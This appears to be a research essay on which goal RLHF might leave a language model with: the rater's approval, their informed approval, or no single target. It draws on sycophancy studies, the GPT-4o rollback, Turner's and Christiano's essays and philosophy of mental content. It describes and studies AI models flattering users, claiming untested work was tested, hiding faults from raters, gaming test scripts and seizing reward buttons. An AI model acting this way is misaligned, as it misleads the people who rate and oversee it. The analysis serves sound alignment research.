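If a model valued the rater's approval, its goal would be for a person to think well of its work. A high reward-model score or passed tests would matter only as a sign of that approval or a way to get it. The model would gain nothing by rewriting a test script to make its program pass unless a person then thought better of the program.

One reason to expect an AI to value the rater's approval is that this goal fits so many training tasks. Reward models, rubrics and test scripts have little in common, but developers mostly build them to stand in for somebody's opinion of the work. When people do the rating, answers about recipes and tax law both get high marks if the rater thinks well of them. Seeking the rater's approval therefore fits far more of training than a narrow preference, such as one for triple spaces.

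Language models also encounter approval-seeking before anyone rates their answers, because the text they first learn from is full of pupils trying to please teachers and applicants trying to impress employers. To predict how such a scene continues, a model has to track what the other person believes and feels. It can therefore represent the wish to be well thought of before RLHF begins, but the same text contains few stories about a score in a training program.

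The view is most plausible for models that learn from conversations in which a person reads the answer and reacts to it. It is less plausible when a reward model or a test script does the grading, because there is then no person whose approval the model could win.

### Four attitudes that count as approval

A rater might like the assistant, feel pleased, believe the work is good, or simply have no complaint. These attitudes often occur together, but a customer can like a plumber and still distrust the plumbing. The order-totalling program with the hidden refund fault separates them:

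| What the model wants from the rater | What it might do about the refund fault |
|---|---|
| To like the assistant | Admits the fault and apologises charmingly, because people warm to candour |
| To be pleased | Praises the shop owner's idea and avoids the subject of refunds, because bad news would spoil the mood |
| To believe the work is good | Presents a list of passed tests, none with a refund, and argues if the rater has doubts |
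| To have no complaint | Avoids inviting a closer look, or notes in small print that refunds are out of scope |

Repairing the fault would usually serve all four aims, so good work is poor evidence of which one a model has.

The attitude the AI values could also be the developer's. In an appendix to his essay for Redwood Research, Mallen describes an AI that wants above all for things to look good to its developer, and for the developer never to notice anything that would prompt a fix. He credits the idea to Sam Marks. This AI would care about everything the developer can inspect, including logs and user reports. If the developer began to measure flattery, the AI would stop flattering users, even those who enjoyed it. Mallen thinks the motivation is highly natural and hard to notice, and expects it to come with other drives that make the AI useful. He doesn't count it as scheming.

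He also describes an assistant that sees itself as following instructions but has come to think users want whatever training rewards. It would mostly act like a reward-seeker. But it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else, and that would not work on a model that valued the reward itself.

### "Say what the user believes"

Telling people what they already believe may be about as easy for an AI to learn as honesty, and it may earn more reward. The blogger simonskade makes this argument in *What Values May an AI Learn?* with an imaginary chatbot that has three parts. One part proposes replies and another predicts how the user will respond. The third, called the critic, predicts the reward from the second part's internal state. The chatbot sends a reply only if the critic rates it highly, so the critic determines what the chatbot values. Early in training,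 the critic might check only whether the user is likely to say "great" or "amazing".

The critic could later learn to favour honesty by comparing each reply with the system's beliefs. This would take little extra computation, because the part that predicts the user's response probably makes that comparison already. But that part also has to model the user's beliefs, so comparing the reply with those is about as simple. The second comparison predicts reward better because, as Cotra pointed out, evaluators with false beliefs reward answers that match those beliefs. Each time honesty predicts the wrong reward, training weakens the critic's preference for it.

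Suppose a rater rewards answers that match their own beliefs and is right on 90% of questions. A model that always answers truthfully earns the reward 90% of the time. A model that tries to match the rater's beliefs earns it with probability $p$, the rate at which it predicts those beliefs correctly. If it has no information about the rater's mistakes, its best prediction may be the true answer, in which case $p = 0.9$ and the two models behave identically. Any clue about where this rater goes wrong raises $p$, and users supply such clues whenever they state their opinions.

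One limit of the argument, which simonskade acknowledges, is that the imaginary critic learns from scratch, while current language models have no separate critic and start from human patterns of reasoning. The argument also doesn't clearly show that the critic would settle on tracking the user's beliefs. If the critic comes to track whatever best predicts reward, a reward model's quirks should displace the user's beliefs, just as those beliefs displaced the truth. In fact, simonskade expects that the critic may end up tracking reward itself or something very close to it.

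### Why this target gives a motive to manage beliefs

A rater's opinion of the program depends on what the rater believes about it. A model that values that opinion can raise it by improving the program or by making the rater believe the program is better than it is, and it has reason to choose whichever is easier. Writing "I have tested every case" takes far less work than making the program handle refunds. The model could also mislead the rater without lying, by mentioning only the tests that passed or by suggesting a trial on a day without refunds. RLHF has already made some models better at convincing people of wrong answers, though that alone doesn't show that convincing people was their goal.

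More careful checking makes repair relatively more attractive, but simonskade thinks a smarter AI might eventually understand the rater's psychology well enough to predict exactly what would earn it reward.

A model that values the rater's approval would be satisfied by approval won through deception or charm, because that approval is real. Threats would not satisfy it, because a rater who enters a high rating under threat raises the score without approving of anything.

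### What sycophancy research has found

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

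The researchers also examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Optimising against the preference model used for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

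Agreeing with the user is sometimes appropriate, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral claims, though, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one, so a model that valued approval would need to know whose approval it was seeking.

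Models respond to information about the user. In one study, when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the question, all 14 models tested became more likely to endorse claims they should have challenged, by 7 percentage points on average. Another person's profile made little difference. Without a profile, the models gave in on 34.2% of questions from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. A model that wanted approval would behave this way, but so would one that had learned from human text how people talk to stubborn people they know.

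Sycophancy can also come from an automated grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rubrics rewarded agreement. One rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. They then trained a small model on rubrics rather than people's approval, using 20 values selected because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values.

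### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

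Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and its other evaluations looked good. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

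Users' momentary reactions therefore differed from the experts' more considered judgement. A thumbs-up may record little more than pleasure at reading an answer. Long-term satisfaction is harder to win with flattery, but it is still the person's actual approval, so a shop owner who never discovers the refund fault could stay satisfied for years.

The episode is better evidence about what the training rewarded than about what the model valued. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days, so the episode gives little support, at least for this model, to Mallen's idea of an AI that wants to look good to its developer.

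### Agreement and praise inside the model

If a single wish for approval produced all sycophancy, its different forms might share an internal cause. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for one by comparing three behaviours: agreeing with a claim the model could identify as false, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. For each behaviour, they subtracted the model's average internal state when the behaviour was absent from its average when it was present. They could then strengthen the behaviour by adding the resulting direction to the model's internal state.

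In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sincere and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed sincere agreement and praise by about 1 point.

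The split between sincere and sycophantic agreement is harder to interpret than the split between agreement and praise. The two kinds of agreement differ by definition in whether the user is right, so the directions may partly reflect the model's knowledge of the answer. The researchers also added the praise to the examples themselves, so it was artificial. In a follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Vennemeyer and four co-authors found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work.

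Giving in to a complaint also seems to differ from adopting the user's opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that certain attention heads, components that move information between words, carry the user's stated opinion to where the model chooses its answer. Switching these heads off greatly reduced sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. The challenge "Are you sure?", which offers no alternative answer, worked through different heads that suppressed the model's original answer.

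Sycophantic answers that read alike may have different causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy. A classifier that saw only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal states from layer 14 onward.

These findings make it risky to infer a single motive when a model both flatters and agrees. The two behaviors could still share an aim, just as a salesman may use compliments and concessions, which take different skills, to make the same sale.

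### Whether sycophancy is only a habit

A model might agree with people because it gives too much weight to whatever a prompt contains, not because it values their approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took factual questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. When the user and the source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

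The researchers also varied who would see the answer, telling the models either that the user would see it or that only a private grader would, and that their score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. A model that was agreeing just to please the user should have given in less when the user couldn't see its answer. Wanting the private grader's approval wouldn't explain the wrong answers either, since that grader scored only accuracy.

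In a separate experiment on open models, Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. This also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, which suggests that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights.

Earlier work on smaller models also points to habit. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that seven models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference. The seven included OPT and Pythia, which had been trained only to continue text, not on raters' judgements. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that sycophancy was already present at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

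The source of the claim still makes some difference. "I believe" swayed the smaller models more than "they believe", and the recent models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Overweighting evidence also can't easily explain flattery. A user who says "I wrote this poem" gives no evidence that the poem is good, yet the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested became more positive about it.

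Politeness learned from human text could explain that result without any wish for approval. The two explanations predict different behavior toward a rater whose earlier replies show that compliments irritate them. A model with a fixed habit of flattery would keep complimenting this rater, but one that valued the rater's approval would stop, and might describe the faulty order program bluntly, without mentioning refunds.

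## The view that it values informed approval

An AI that valued informed approval would have a reason to fix the refund bug in the order-totalling program, or at least mention it, even if the rater would never otherwise find out about it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a target of this kind in *Approval directed agents*, an essay from the 2010s. He imagines an agent that estimates how its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer never has to rate anything. Christiano was proposing a way to build AI systems, but a trained model might also come to value this kind of approval without anyone planning it.

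Let $V(a, b)$ be how favourably a rater with beliefs $b$ regards an action $a$. Leaving uncertainty aside, the rater's approval and informed approval differ only in the beliefs:

$$\text{rater's approval: } \max_a V(a, b_a) \qquad\qquad \text{informed approval: } \max_a V(a, b^*)$$

Here $b_a$ is what the rater believes after the model has acted, and $b^*$ is what the rater would believe if they knew the relevant facts. Suppose the faulty program with a reassuring note would get 0.9 from a rater who trusted the note and 0.2 from one who knew about the fault. A repaired program would arrive a day late and get 0.8 from either rater. A model that values the rater's approval sends the faulty program, and a model that values informed approval sends the repaired one. The note changes $b_a$ but not $b^*$, so the second model gains nothing by adding it.

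Christiano points out a complication when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if it drives across, and believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so the agent drives. One remedy is to make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a collapse were rated −1,000 and turning back from a sound bridge 0.9, driving would have an expected rating of about −9 and the agent would turn back. Christiano's other remedy is for the overseer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. Informed approval of a gamble can therefore mean either that the rater would be glad the model took it or that the rater would think it sensible to take.

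### More facts, more time, hindsight or help

Christiano allows the overseer a very long time, powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on whether people should value what an improved version of themselves would value, lists other improvements, such as vivid knowledge of the facts, freedom from bias and greater empathy. Overseers improved in different ways can disagree, for example about whether the model should deliver the faulty program today or a repaired one next week when the shop has a sale starting tomorrow.

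| What the rater gains | Which program the rater might prefer |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the fault | The repaired one, because customers often return sale goods |
| An afternoon to think, with no new facts | Today's, because the explanation still sounds right on a second reading |
| Hindsight | Today's, because nobody happened to ask for a refund that week |
| An accountant's help | Neither, because the accountant wants refunds listed separately |

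It also matters how much the rater's judgment is improved. Christiano worries that someone who thought for a very long time might stop caring about the real world or decide that they were living in a simulation. He is more comfortable with what a person would say after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, who might need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" might prefer a universe of tiny machines and flickering light to one full of happy puppies, for reasons Carlsmith himself couldn't follow. A model that valued the approval of a rater with a free afternoon and a bug report would act much like a conscientious programmer, but one that valued galaxy Joe's approval could do things that no actual rater would understand.

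### Asking the rater about the plan

A simpler way to rule out deception is to consider what the rater would think of the plan now, before it has affected them. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) compares this idea with an older one, and Steven Byrnes's *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) restates the comparison as four cases.

The first two cases involve a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. An agent that tries to make the function output the highest number may edit the function. An agent that judges its plans with the function it has now would usually reject such an edit, because the current function assigns little value to a future in which it has been edited. The other two cases replace the function with a person. An agent that tries to get the best evaluation from someone may deceive or brainwash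 them. An agent that judges its plans by what the person would think of them now would usually reject brainwashing, because people who haven't been brainwashed dislike the idea.

The third case describes a model that values the rater's approval. The fourth is close to informed approval, because the rater knows about the deception when judging the plan. But Byrnes describes two difficulties. No person could inspect the billions or trillions of plans that a capable AI might consider, so the AI would have to rely on a learned model of the person, which could be wrong. The person may also know too little to judge. Byrnes imagines an AI working on nanotechnology and deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that would mean nothing to its supervisor.

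Because of this ignorance, the rater's present opinion of a plan can differ from informed approval. A shop owner would object at once to a plan to hide the refund fault. But the same owner might accept a plan to round each line of an order before adding the lines up, and object only after learning that this loses a few pence on every order.

### Alex and the Hugh in his head

Byrnes thinks people already do something like the fourth case. He imagines a man named Alex (unrelated to the AI in Cotra's essay) who takes pride in his honesty, partly because he admires Hugh, who thinks honesty matters. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan immediately feels bad to him, even if the real Hugh would never find out. Byrnes adds that other motives might outweigh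 this feeling.

He attributes the feeling to "Approval Reward", a hypothesised part of the brain's innate reward system. It makes us feel good when people we like or admire feel good about us, and it also responds when we only imagine their approval.

It is less clear whether Alex wants Hugh's informed approval. The imagined Hugh knows everything Alex knows about the plan, so Alex can't fool him. But he knows nothing that Alex doesn't, and he has the values Alex thinks Hugh has, which might differ from the real Hugh's if Hugh is a liar. In Byrnes's account, the admired figure could even be a cartoon character.

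Suppose Alex hears that the real Hugh, after much thought, prefers a kind lie to a hurtful truth. This gives Alex a reason to change, and perhaps to ask Hugh about it, if he wants Hugh's informed approval, but not if he wants the approval of the Hugh in his head. A model that valued informed approval would also have to imagine the rater, since nobody actually makes the informed judgement. But it would treat the imagined rater as an estimate that could be wrong and would look for evidence to correct it.

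A commenter on Byrnes's essay worried that if imagined approval drifted from what is good, no feedback would correct it. Byrnes replied that he was studying how such a motive works, not offering a plan for aligning AI. He also said that some people act on their self-image even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. Wanting those people's actual approval can't explain this, but wanting imagined approval could. Wanting informed approval could also explain it if the person acting believed the others had misunderstood.

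### Praise and praiseworthiness

The eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, distinguished the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, which is the wish to deserve praise whether or not anyone gives it. He thought people have both desires, and that the second doesn't come entirely from the first. In support, he observed that praise gives us little pleasure when we know we haven't earned it. He said a woman who wears make-up can't take much pride in compliments on her complexion, because they remind her of what people would think of her real one. He came very close to the idea of informed approval when he wrote that someone who has behaved well without getting credit can still take comfort in how others would regard him "if they were better informed".

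Smith thought society needs people to want to deserve approval, because that desire makes them try to be fit for society. A person who wanted only approval would try to appear fit, and so would fake virtue and hide vice. According to Smith, a wise man praised for something he didn't do would feel he had to correct the mistake immediately. Similarly, a model that valued informed approval might tell a rater who praised its thorough testing that it had never tested refunds.

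Smith found that wise people care little for undeserved praise but can be badly hurt by undeserved blame. He cites Jean Calas, an innocent man executed in Toulouse for murdering his son. In his last words, Calas seemed to mind the disgrace more than the cruelty of his punishment. A model with these motives might refuse credit it hadn't earned but still remove a correct, odd-looking line of code to avoid an unfair complaint.

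Smith describes praiseworthiness both as what better-informed people would praise and as what ought to be praised. The two could differ if the informed people had bad standards. If a shop owner wanted to overcharge customers, a program that overcharged them would win the owner's informed approval without deserving it.

### Whether training could produce it

Smith believed that nature gave people the desire to deserve approval. One reason to think training could give a model a similar desire is that most ratings agree with informed approval. A rater who knows the subject or runs the program will often give about the same rating they would give with all the facts. Raters also make different mistakes, but the facts are the same for all of them, so asking what an informed rater would think is a fairly simple rule that fits most ratings.

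Raters also punish deception when they discover it. Suppose a false claim to have tested everything adds 0.1 to a rating if the rater believes it, and takes off 0.8 if the rater catches it. If raters catch such claims with probability $q$, lying pays on average only when

$$0.1\,(1-q) > 0.8\,q, \qquad \text{that is, when } q < \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

If raters catch more than about 11% of these claims and the model can't tell which ones, training favours never making them. A model that valued informed approval would behave the same way. But as Cotra's argument implies, this pressure weakens as the model gets better at predicting what raters will miss.

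Byrnes doubts that reward alone would produce anything like Alex's pride. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules". The button responds only to what the observer notices, whereas Approval Reward, in his account, responds to a person's own thoughts, so a plan to deceive can feel bad as soon as they think of it. The score in RLHF is more like the button because it depends on the output. However, Byrnes accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learned partly by imitating people. He takes no position on whether this will last as they become more capable.

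Demski identifies a related problem with learning from labels. If people teach an AI what counts as building a bridge by labelling examples, the meaning "what humans labelled as building a bridge" will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended meaning. More examples can't rule it out, because any label people add will fit it too. Similarly, "what the raters approved of" fits the ratings at least as well as "what they would have approved of if they had known more", and it fits better wherever the raters were mistaken. But fit alone doesn't determine which of these a network will learn, and the network may already have learned the idea of deserving approval from human text.

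### Full-information accounts of a person's good

Philosophers have used a similar idealisation to explain what is good for a person. On full-information accounts, as Norlin (1995) summarises them, a person's good is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood and could vividly imagine their situation and the lives open to them. Like the informed-approval view, these accounts rely on an attitude that nobody actually has, but they concern a person's own good rather than approval of somebody else's work.

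Richard Brandt's version uses what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person considers all the available relevant information (Velleman, 1988). Peter Railton's version concerns advice. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) states it as the view that something is good for me if my fully informed self, while considering my situation, would want me to want it. A fully informed traveller has no use for a map but would want their lost self to want one. Similarly, a rater who knew all about the refund fault would not need a test to find it, but would want their uninformed self to have that test. A model that valued informed approval would write the test only if it cared about what the informed rater would want for the actual rater.

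Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" views. She explains that they appeal partly because they seem to provide a standard for comparing very different lives, even if nobody can use it to make a choice. But Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that a person's outlook changes over time, so the informed person may not give a single answer. Murphy (1999) quotes another, that the limitations these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, someone who knew exactly what every other life was like might be unable to enjoy a quiet life as the person living it does.

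Rosati argues that the judgements of our fully informed selves have no authority over us. According to Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati thinks accounts that give these judgements authority identify a person with their current motives. They therefore can't properly address what kind of person to be, since someone's ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are themselves part of their motives.

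The dispute over authority matters less for a model's target. A model could value a rater's informed approval even if that approval didn't determine what is good, just as a man might want to live as his late father would have wished without thinking his father was always right. But the objection about many voices still applies, because the model needs some answer to act on. Informed raters would agree on whether the order program handles refunds, but if a user asked whether to leave a marriage, equally well-informed versions of that user might give different answers.

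### How the facts are presented

Loeb (1995) argues against Brandt that anyone who learns the facts has to learn them in some order and in some words. If the presentation affects what a person ends up wanting, the result doesn't depend on the facts alone. This weakens the appeal of full-information accounts, which are attractive because we expect informed desires to be better than uninformed ones. Loeb thinks Railton's account handles this problem better, but weakens the link between a person's good and what can motivate that person. He concludes that philosophers should abandon the full-information approach.

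The same problem affects a rater's informed approval. A rater might accept the order program's fault after hearing "the total is wrong on two days in a hundred" but reject it after hearing "this will put false figures in your accounts", though both could be true. Carlsmith gives a harder example, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose it would convert a particular altruist. She can't decide whether reading it is part of becoming informed by asking the self who has read it, because that self would say the novel gave her insight.

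If the target doesn't specify how the facts are presented to the rater, a model could count on informed approval for anything that some accurate presentation would persuade the rater to accept. A very persuasive model might find such a presentation for almost anything. It would never have to deceive the actual rater, but the rater's imagined approval would no longer restrain it much.

One response is to require approval under every fair presentation. This works for the refund fault, since a rater who heard both descriptions would probably want it repaired. But it is hard to say what counts as fair. Carlsmith considers distrusting any method of persuasion that would work whatever its content, such as a pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything. This rule would also count against love of one's home town, since most people would have become attached to a different town if they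 had grown up there. And it would not exclude the novel, which persuades by its content.

Another response is to let the rater, as they are now, decide which presentations count, as in Demski's fourth case. The altruist could then exclude the novel. But a rater convinced that the Sun goes round the Earth could also exclude an astronomer's evidence.

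## The view that it has no single target

The four views so far each assume that training leaves a model valuing one particular thing. This could be wrong in two ways. Training might build many habits that together score well, none of them concerned with the score or anyone's approval. Or the model might want approval without there being any fact about which kind it wants. Either could be true without the other, since a model could have many habits that each have a definite aim, or a single aim that is vague.

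### Habits that don't involve reward

Turner makes the first claim in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the policy-gradient formula, the score only multiplies a change to the weights. It strengthens whatever computation led to the output, which may not have involved reward at all. A model can therefore get better at earning reward without representing it.

Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. Before going, you may have thought that the restaurant was nearby or that seeing everyone would be fun. The taste of the pizza makes those thoughts more likely to guide you next time. You would become more inclined to seek reward mainly if you had already been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

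He also imagines someone training an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. This strengthens the computations for recognising trash and picking it up. Suppose the AI later works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again and less likely to put trash away. An AI that cares about putting trash away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. In a footnote, Quintin Pope adds that the AI might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values, so even an AI that seized the button might not value reward.

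Cotra argued that a model pursuing any substitute for reward will sometimes get less reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

This reply is weaker when the match is imperfect, as it usually is with human raters. Lukas Finnveden made much the same point as Cotra in the comments on Turner's essay, arguing that a model can almost always score a little higher by predicting the rating. Byrnes answered that training doesn't always select the policy with the slightly higher score. Regularisation, a pressure towards simpler solutions, could favour a policy that scores a little lower. The first few examples could also teach a model to value the completed task, the reward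 or both, before training includes any case where they differ.

### Whether training would strengthen a general habit

If a model's answers improve when it reasons about what the grader is looking for, training will strengthen that habit, just as it strengthens the habit of checking for refunds. Christiano made a similar point in reply to Turner.

Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why the general habit might become stronger than specialised ones. A model has no specialised habit for an unfamiliar kind of task, but it may still be able to work out what would score well. Training then strengthens the general habit. If 1,000 rewarded episodes are spread evenly over 20 kinds of task, a habit that helps with every kind is strengthened 1,000 times, but one that helps with only one kind is strengthened 50 times. Mallen compares this to the way language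 models learn general patterns instead of memorising each text.

Turner had already conceded part of this in his 2022 essay, where he wrote that training on a broad mix of tasks, from mazes to sonnets, might strengthen thinking about reward across all of them. But he added that the same training selects equally for agents that just do the rewarded activities. Mallen also describes a case that supports Turner's view. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, a model could score as well as possible with one motive for each, and a general habit of thinking about reward would add little.

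The general habit must also affect the model's outputs before training can strengthen it. Marks and colleagues built a model to please reward models, and it did become more responsive to them during training, but the researchers had first taught it what reward models like.

### Models that openly try to pass tests

Some models now write in their reasoning that they intend to pass the tests, and then take a shortcut to pass them. This looks like evidence against Turner's 2022 essay. Turner responds in a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, that the 2022 essay was only about reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. He thinks nearly everything people call reward hacking in current models is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce high-scoring output, such as writing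 the expected answers into a program.

He doesn't accept a model's mention of reward as proof either. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AIs. It may also want reward as a means to something else.

This defence is convincing against the view that the model values the score, but less so against the view that it values the grader's verdict. A model that studies a test script to find out what will pass already represents its grader. If it did this on every task, including new ones, it would have something close to a single target, even if it never thought about the score used to update its weights.

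Turner has also withdrawn his argument that models learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. Language models have already read about reward, so he now thinks it more likely that training could strengthen a concern for it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that mainly pursues the reward signal.

### When two targets never separate

Turner's red goal also illustrates the second claim. Suppose the agent always goes to the goal. It might want to reach the goal or to reach red things, and training never gave it a reason to prefer one over the other. There may be no correct answer about which it wants, not even an unknown one. The same could be true of a model for which the rater's approval, the grader's verdict and the score always agreed.

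The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar problem about frogs, which philosophers have long discussed. A frog catches flies by flicking out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. The state in its visual system that triggers the tongue might represent a fly, food, a small dark moving thing or a pattern on the retina. Which one it represents determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small dark moving things.

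The problem of distal content, or distality problem, concerns which link in a causal chain a state represents. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image on a frog's retina, and the image triggers the frog's visual state. When we see a chair, we represent the chair and not the light coming from it, and a theory of content has to explain why.

The disjunction problem is easiest to see in the theory that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The paper caused your thought, so on this theory the thought represents "cats or crumpled paper", and you weren't mistaken. A better theory has to include the right causes and exclude the wrong ones.

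A single object also has many properties that could be the target. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga discusses neurons that help dragonflies catch prey. A mosquito is small, nutritious and free of poison, and all three properties helped earlier dragonflies survive. He argues that a theory can pick the right link in the causal chain and still leave open which of the mosquito's properties the neurons represent.

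Both difficulties apply to approval. Raters' opinions shape the verdict of the reward model trained on them, and that verdict determines the score. A rater's actual opinion is also usually the one they would hold if they knew more, so a single opinion is an example of both the rater's approval and informed approval.

Saying that the model values all four targets at once doesn't help. Artiga rejects the similar idea that a dragonfly represents a black, nutritious, unpoisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito, because science and common sense don't attribute anything like that to dragonflies. The combination would also be a fifth target, and a model that valued it would be dissatisfied whenever any of the four was missing. Training in which all four were always present gives no particular reason to expect this.

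### Dretske, Millikan and Fodor on approval

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function when selection or learning recruits it for that purpose. He saw that this can leave open what the state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. The magnets could have the function of indicating either north or the lack of oxygen. Dretske therefore suggested in 1986 that a creature's states have definite content only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. Its states then can't be taken to represent a fixed list of nearby signs instead, because the creature can always learn new ones.

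By this standard, a model could have a concept of the rater's approval if it kept learning new signs of it, such as a thumbs-up, a thank-you or a second order from the same customer. But if the signs also included passed tests, which involve no rater, what they shared would be closer to a good verdict. Loewer objected that learning ends when a creature dies, so the list of signs is fixed after all. A language model's weights stop changing when training ends, although it can still pick up new signs within a conversation.

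Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses a state, and at what had to be true for that use to bring a benefit. Snapping fed the frog only when food was there, so the state represents frog food. In a model, the corresponding system chooses the words. Training strengthened it when the score was high, regardless of what anyone thought of the answer. Millikan's theory therefore seems to imply that the model's concept of "approval" refers to a high score, even if the model only responds to signs that people are pleased.

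Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how odd such a result can be. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to see it, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. Pietroski says they want to see red. On Millikan's theory, which she defends here, their state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it. Likewise, if a grader began marking down answers that pleased people, a model drawn to signs of pleasure might keep producing them and score lower, whatever its concept meant on Millikan's theory.

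Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. If every small dark moving thing near a frog is a fly, snapping at flies is as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping kept animals alive. Similarly, if raters cared about neat formatting and never noticed the correct totals that came with it, training selected for the formatting. But this reply can't single out one target from a chain of causes that all contributed, as the rater's approval, the verdict and the score did.

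Fodor first published his own solution, asymmetric dependence, in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. In this theory, the thought is about cats because crumpled paper can make you think of a cat only because cats do, while cats would still make you think of cats if paper never did.

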